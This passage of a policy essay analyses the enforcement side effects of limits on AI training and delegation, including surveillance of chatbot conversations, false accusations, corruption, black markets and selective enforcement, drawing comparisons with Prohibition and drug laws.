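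Hidden projects would lead governments to ask for more investigative powers. Scher, who helped write the draft treaty on superintelligence, lists 28 ways to check for forbidden AI research. They include search warrants, sting operations, lie detectors, monitoring software on researchers' work devices and automated reading of what people ask AI models to do. Warrants and stings would mostly affect a limited number of specialists, but automated reading could cover everyone who used a monitored data centre. Scher warns that governments could use these methods for political repression. Even with them, governments could miss small projects. He cites an estimate that about half the new methods behind two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

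A training limit would probably bring new powers over researchers and data centres. The main uncertainty is whether those powers would stay narrow. They could stay narrow only as long as the models already in public use were safe.

Rules on using AI to make decisions about other people require secret investigation much less often, because an employee dismissed by software can start a case herself and officials can then ask the employer for its records. These rules would probably widen police powers very little, unless so many employers hid their use of software that complaints became rare.

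Limits on people's own delegation have no natural complainant and would give governments the strongest reason to search private conversations.

### What chatbot records make possible

Chatbot companies store conversations on their own servers, where automated systems and employees can read them, as Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*. Bootleggers' customers left no such record of their drinking. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI greatly reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance. Suppose 100 million people each have 500 conversations a year, and software can check one for a tenth of a cent. Checking all 50 billion would cost $50 million, about as much as 540 American wiretaps cost in 2025.

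AI companies already look for threats of violence and sometimes report users without a government request. In September 2026 a woman in Florida told the chatbot Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic, which makes Claude, detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account used for conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

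OpenAI now reports many more users to the police. It used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its new quarterly total. If the two figures count the same thing, the annual rate has risen more than 25-fold. These cases concern threats of violence, where a missed warning can lead to deaths, so companies might be less eager to report forbidden delegation. But they already have most of the systems they would need to report it.

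Governments are also asking for more records. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 13 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2024. OpenAI received 75 in the same period a year later and, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, 146 in the first half of 2026. User growth could explain some of the rise. Chatbot conversations also lack the legal protection that conversations with a lawyer have. A federal judge in New York refused to shield a finance executive's conversations with Claude from prosecutors, according to *Разговорите с ChatGPT могат да стигнат до съда*, a report by the Bulgarian news outlet Сега.

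The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, so it does not stop a company from scanning its own users' conversations. The amendment may do more to limit what police can demand. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that police carry out a search when they obtain even two hours of a phone's location history from Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital records. Under that doctrine, people lose their constitutional privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. If a law ordered companies to scan for forbidden delegation, the amendment might also apply to those scans, because courts can treat a private search as a government search if officials require it.

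Users would find it hard to know what might get them reported. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies, and none disclosed which specific facts trigger a referral or whether the company tells the user afterwards. Outside companies may also have records of the conversations. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that 17 of 20 popular chatbots included components from outside companies, and that some chatbots sent those companies the full text of conversations.

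A limit on individuals' delegation to AI would very likely lead to wider surveillance, though companies might do most of it on the government's behalf. The main uncertainty is how much surveillance courts would let companies do. Users who ran models on their own computers would avoid it altogether.

### Correct and false accusations

Suppose companies use software to monitor 100 million people, and 1 percent of them, or 1 million, break a limit on delegation. The software flags 95 percent of the offenders, or 950,000 people, but also 1 percent of the innocent people, or 990,000. A flagged person is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, because innocent people outnumber offenders 99 to 1.

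If 10 percent of people broke the rule, the same software would flag 9.5 million people correctly and 900,000 wrongly. When fewer people break the rule, ordinary policing gets easier, but scanning everyone becomes less fair because a larger share of the people flagged are innocent.

Better software with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, about what the AI-text detector Pangram achieved on old web pages, would cut false accusations from 990,000 to 9,900. But forbidden delegation would probably be harder to recognise than AI writing. A record might show that a manager asked a chatbot to rank suppliers, but not whether she then considered the choice herself.

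Human reviewers could correct many of the mistakes. Checking all 1.94 million flags at ten minutes each would take about 190 people working full time, which a large government could afford. If the reviewers cleared 90 percent of the innocent and mistakenly cleared 10 percent of the guilty, 855,000 correct accusations and 99,000 false ones would remain. The reviewers would also have read the private conversations of 990,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

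Continuous monitoring could make false accusations more common. If software wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent people each month, and each month's errors were independent, about 11 percent of innocent people would be falsely accused at least once in a year. In practice, the software would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly because their lawful work resembled the forbidden kind.

### Corruption

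Prohibition agents and anti-drug officials took bribes from sellers who earned far more than they did, and neither side had a reason to report the bribes. Limits on chips could create the same two conditions. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would be worth $300 million. Its owner could offer an inspector 1 percent of that, or $3 million, which is more than most inspectors earn in twenty years.

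With few sites to inspect, each inspector is more valuable to bribe but also easier to supervise. Under the draft treaty's joint inspections, a developer would have to corrupt officials of two rival governments. Corruption under a training limit would therefore probably be rare but serious, with customs and export officials more exposed to it than treaty inspectors. This forecast is uncertain mainly because it relies on reasoning about incentives, since the known chip-smuggling prosecutions include no charges of bribing officials.

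An employer has little reason to bribe anyone over a penalty as small as the $500 in California's employment law. Unlike a bootlegger's customer, an employee could also protest if an official dropped their case without good reason. Higher penalties would make bribery more tempting, but it would probably remain a minor problem.

People who delegate their own small tasks would gain too little to bribe anyone, but firms that delegated large decisions could gain a lot. If the law let a firm follow an AI's investment advice once a licensed adviser had approved it, some advisers might approve anything for a fee. An adviser who spent two minutes on each approval could sign 240 in an eight-hour day. Doctors in the 1920s could similarly write whisky prescriptions for people who just wanted a drink. Selling approvals would defeat the rule just as well as bribing public officials, and it seems more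 likely. How common it became would depend on whether regulators checked the quality of reviews or only the paperwork.

Large AI companies may also be able to weaken the rules legally. Barnett expects them to become more powerful and to lobby against restraint, possibly using their own AI systems to influence public opinion.

### Black markets

Alcohol and drugs support black markets because someone has to make and move every bottle or dose. AI models are much easier to supply, since anyone with a copy can make more, and a connection carrying 100 megabytes a second can copy a leading open model in about three hours. A seller who risked prison would want to be paid for the risk, but would have to compete with people abroad or enthusiasts at home who gave the same file away.

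Drug gangs also fight over territory, because a dealer on a busy corner takes customers from anyone else who sells there. Someone who supplies AI online can reach customers anywhere. Illegal AI markets would therefore probably be much less violent than illegal drug markets, though this is an inference from how the goods differ, because nobody has observed an illegal AI market at scale.

Sellers could still make money from whatever remained scarce. Smugglers already sell chips, and owners of hidden clusters could rent out computing time by the hour. If legal chatbots had to refuse certain tasks, people could sell foreign accounts or ways around the refusals. Buyers could not sue a seller who gave them a weaker model than promised, so fraud might be common, as it was in the drug trade when dealers sold fentanyl as heroin.

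Suppliers would also look for products that the law did not cover. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* says drug suppliers responded to the Controlled Substances Act by creating synthetic drugs that had similar effects to banned ones but were not on the government's list. A list of banned models could have the same weakness if people altered a model until software no longer recognised it. Scher thinks a list of approved models would be safer, because nobody can reliably prove what a model is unable to do. But he notes that the closest existing technology, which is meant to stop people copying films and music without permission, has a poor record. Limits on chips would also reward anyone who could do more with fewer of them, much as Prohibition favoured strong liquor over beer.

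A training limit would almost certainly create a black market in chips and computing power, since one already exists under export controls. Its size is very uncertain because estimates of existing chip smuggling vary widely. A limit on people's own delegation would create a significant black market only if legal providers refused the forbidden tasks and free models could not do them well enough. Rules on delegating decisions about other people would create hardly any black market, mainly a trade in signatures, because an employer can buy the software legally and breaks the law only by how it uses it.

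### Selective enforcement

Police enforcing Prohibition and the drug laws concentrated on people they could easily see. Limits on people's own delegation to AI would expose those with accessible records, such as an office worker with a monitored laptop. The firm's owner could avoid that monitoring by running a model on a private machine. Eight H100 chips cost about $240,000, which a rich person or a company might be able to afford but few employees could. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, so people with technical skill could also avoid detection. Wealthy Americans in the 1920s had a similar advantage when they drank in private clubs.

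Scanning every account could treat people more equally than police patrols do, because software can check a banker's conversations as easily as a cleaner's. But courts could not try nearly two million accused people in a year, so officials would still have to choose whom to pursue. Software errors could also affect some groups more than others, as when early AI-text detectors wrongly flagged people writing in a second language. Selective enforcement is probably the effect most likely to recur under this kind of rule. The main uncertainty is whether scanning every account would remove more bias from the choice of suspects than its errors would add.

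Rules on decisions about other people would leave officials less choice about whom to investigate, because complaints would direct many of their investigations. But where complaints depend on notice from the employer, as in California, honest employers could attract more complaints than dishonest ones. Workers with a union or a lawyer would also find it easier to complain. Enforcement would therefore probably be somewhat selective, though random inspections could make it less so if governments paid for them.

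Selective enforcement would probably be mild at declared sites, because a training limit would apply to so few large data centres that officials could inspect every declared one. Officials would have more choice over whom to investigate when searching for hidden projects, and nobody knows how fairly they would choose. Scher proposes gathering intelligence on people and organisations with the relevant skills, and a government could use that as an excuse to investigate its critics.

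### Loss of legitimacy

Prohibition lost support partly because its enforcement was intrusive, and Oregon's drug decriminalisation lost support partly because the police seemed powerless. A limit on what people themselves delegate to AI could have both problems, because some people could be falsely accused while widespread violations went unpunished. Violations of employers' AI rules are already common.

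Frequent violations do not always destroy support for a rule. In *Every law is unenforceable*, Kotsko responds to a critic who called UC Berkeley law school's near-total ban on AI for schoolwork "unrealistic". He accepts that online activity is very hard to track, but considers the objection a kind of learned helplessness about technology. ICML's ban on AI in peer review provides some evidence for his view, because many reviewers obeyed it and violations do not seem to have ended support for it. But those reviewers shared professional standards, and the public may not agree that delegation is wrong. Many limits may depend on voluntary obedience anyway. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 127 provisions that prohibited a use, capability or outcome of AI, few of which came with a way to detect violations.

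Limits on people's own delegation to AI would probably lose legitimacy if governments enforced them heavily, unless most people already thought the conduct was wrong. Public agreement is the main uncertainty, as it was under Prohibition, which worked much better in rural counties that supported it than in cities.

Rules on decisions about other people should keep support more easily, because a worker dismissed by software can see how human review might help her. These rules mainly burden employers rather than the public. Their main weakness is that people could see human review as a sham if managers approved all of the software's recommendations without reading them.

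Under a training limit, few people would face inspections or prosecution. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier AI research would reduce the total effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, partly because investors and companies usually obey the law, but he calls this figure speculative. The wider public would mainly notice the benefits it no longer received. Barnett expects restraint to become harder as people come to depend on AI, even though existing models could stay available. A successful halt might also lose support because people would not see the disaster it had prevented. Moderate drinkers similarly lost interest in Prohibition once the saloons closed. A training limit's legitimacy would probably depend on whether the public still believed advanced AI was dangerous.

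### Whether a large enough harm would justify the costs

Supporters of a training limit can accept most of these forecasts and still want the limit. Barnett thinks the risks of continuing AI development, including human extinction, probably outweigh the immediate costs of restraining it. The argument compares expected harms:

expected benefit = fall in the probability of disaster × size of the disaster

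Suppose a limit lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone by 0.01 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 800,000 lives on average. That is more than ten times the number of Americans who died from synthetic opioids in the worst year of the fentanyl epidemic. A benefit this large could justify enforcement costs that few people would accept to reduce drinking.

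This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to a limit that makes the disaster less likely. Drug deaths gave governments a strong reason to act, but long prison terms were still ineffective at raising drug prices. Believing in a greater harm also does not prevent any of the five effects. It could make some worse, because officials who fear extinction have a reason to accept wider searches and more false accusations.

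A training limit might have to stop every secret project, because one could be enough to cause a disaster. If officials have a 95 percent chance of stopping each of three independent projects, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one succeeds. With 100 projects, the chance is over 99 percent. The argument from the size of the harm is therefore strongest when only a few organisations can build a dangerous model, which is also when governments would need the least surveillance.

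The harm that Kulveit and colleagues fear from gradual disempowerment comes instead from the total amount of delegation. A rule that reduced delegation by a third might help even if millions of people broke it, just as Prohibition could reduce cirrhosis deaths without ending drinking. But such a rule would affect many more people, and it is even less certain how much it would reduce the danger. A very large harm therefore justifies a limit on training more readily than a general limit on what people delegate in their own lives.

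Enforcement could also do much more harm than it did under Prohibition. A government that read everyone's conversations to find forbidden delegation could use the same system against its opponents. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will give states influence over their citizens, and mass monitoring could add to that influence and so speed up gradual disempowerment. The monitoring would itself be a form of delegation, because only AI could read 50 billion conversations a year. People could review each accusation, but they would have to trust the software about the conversations it did not flag.
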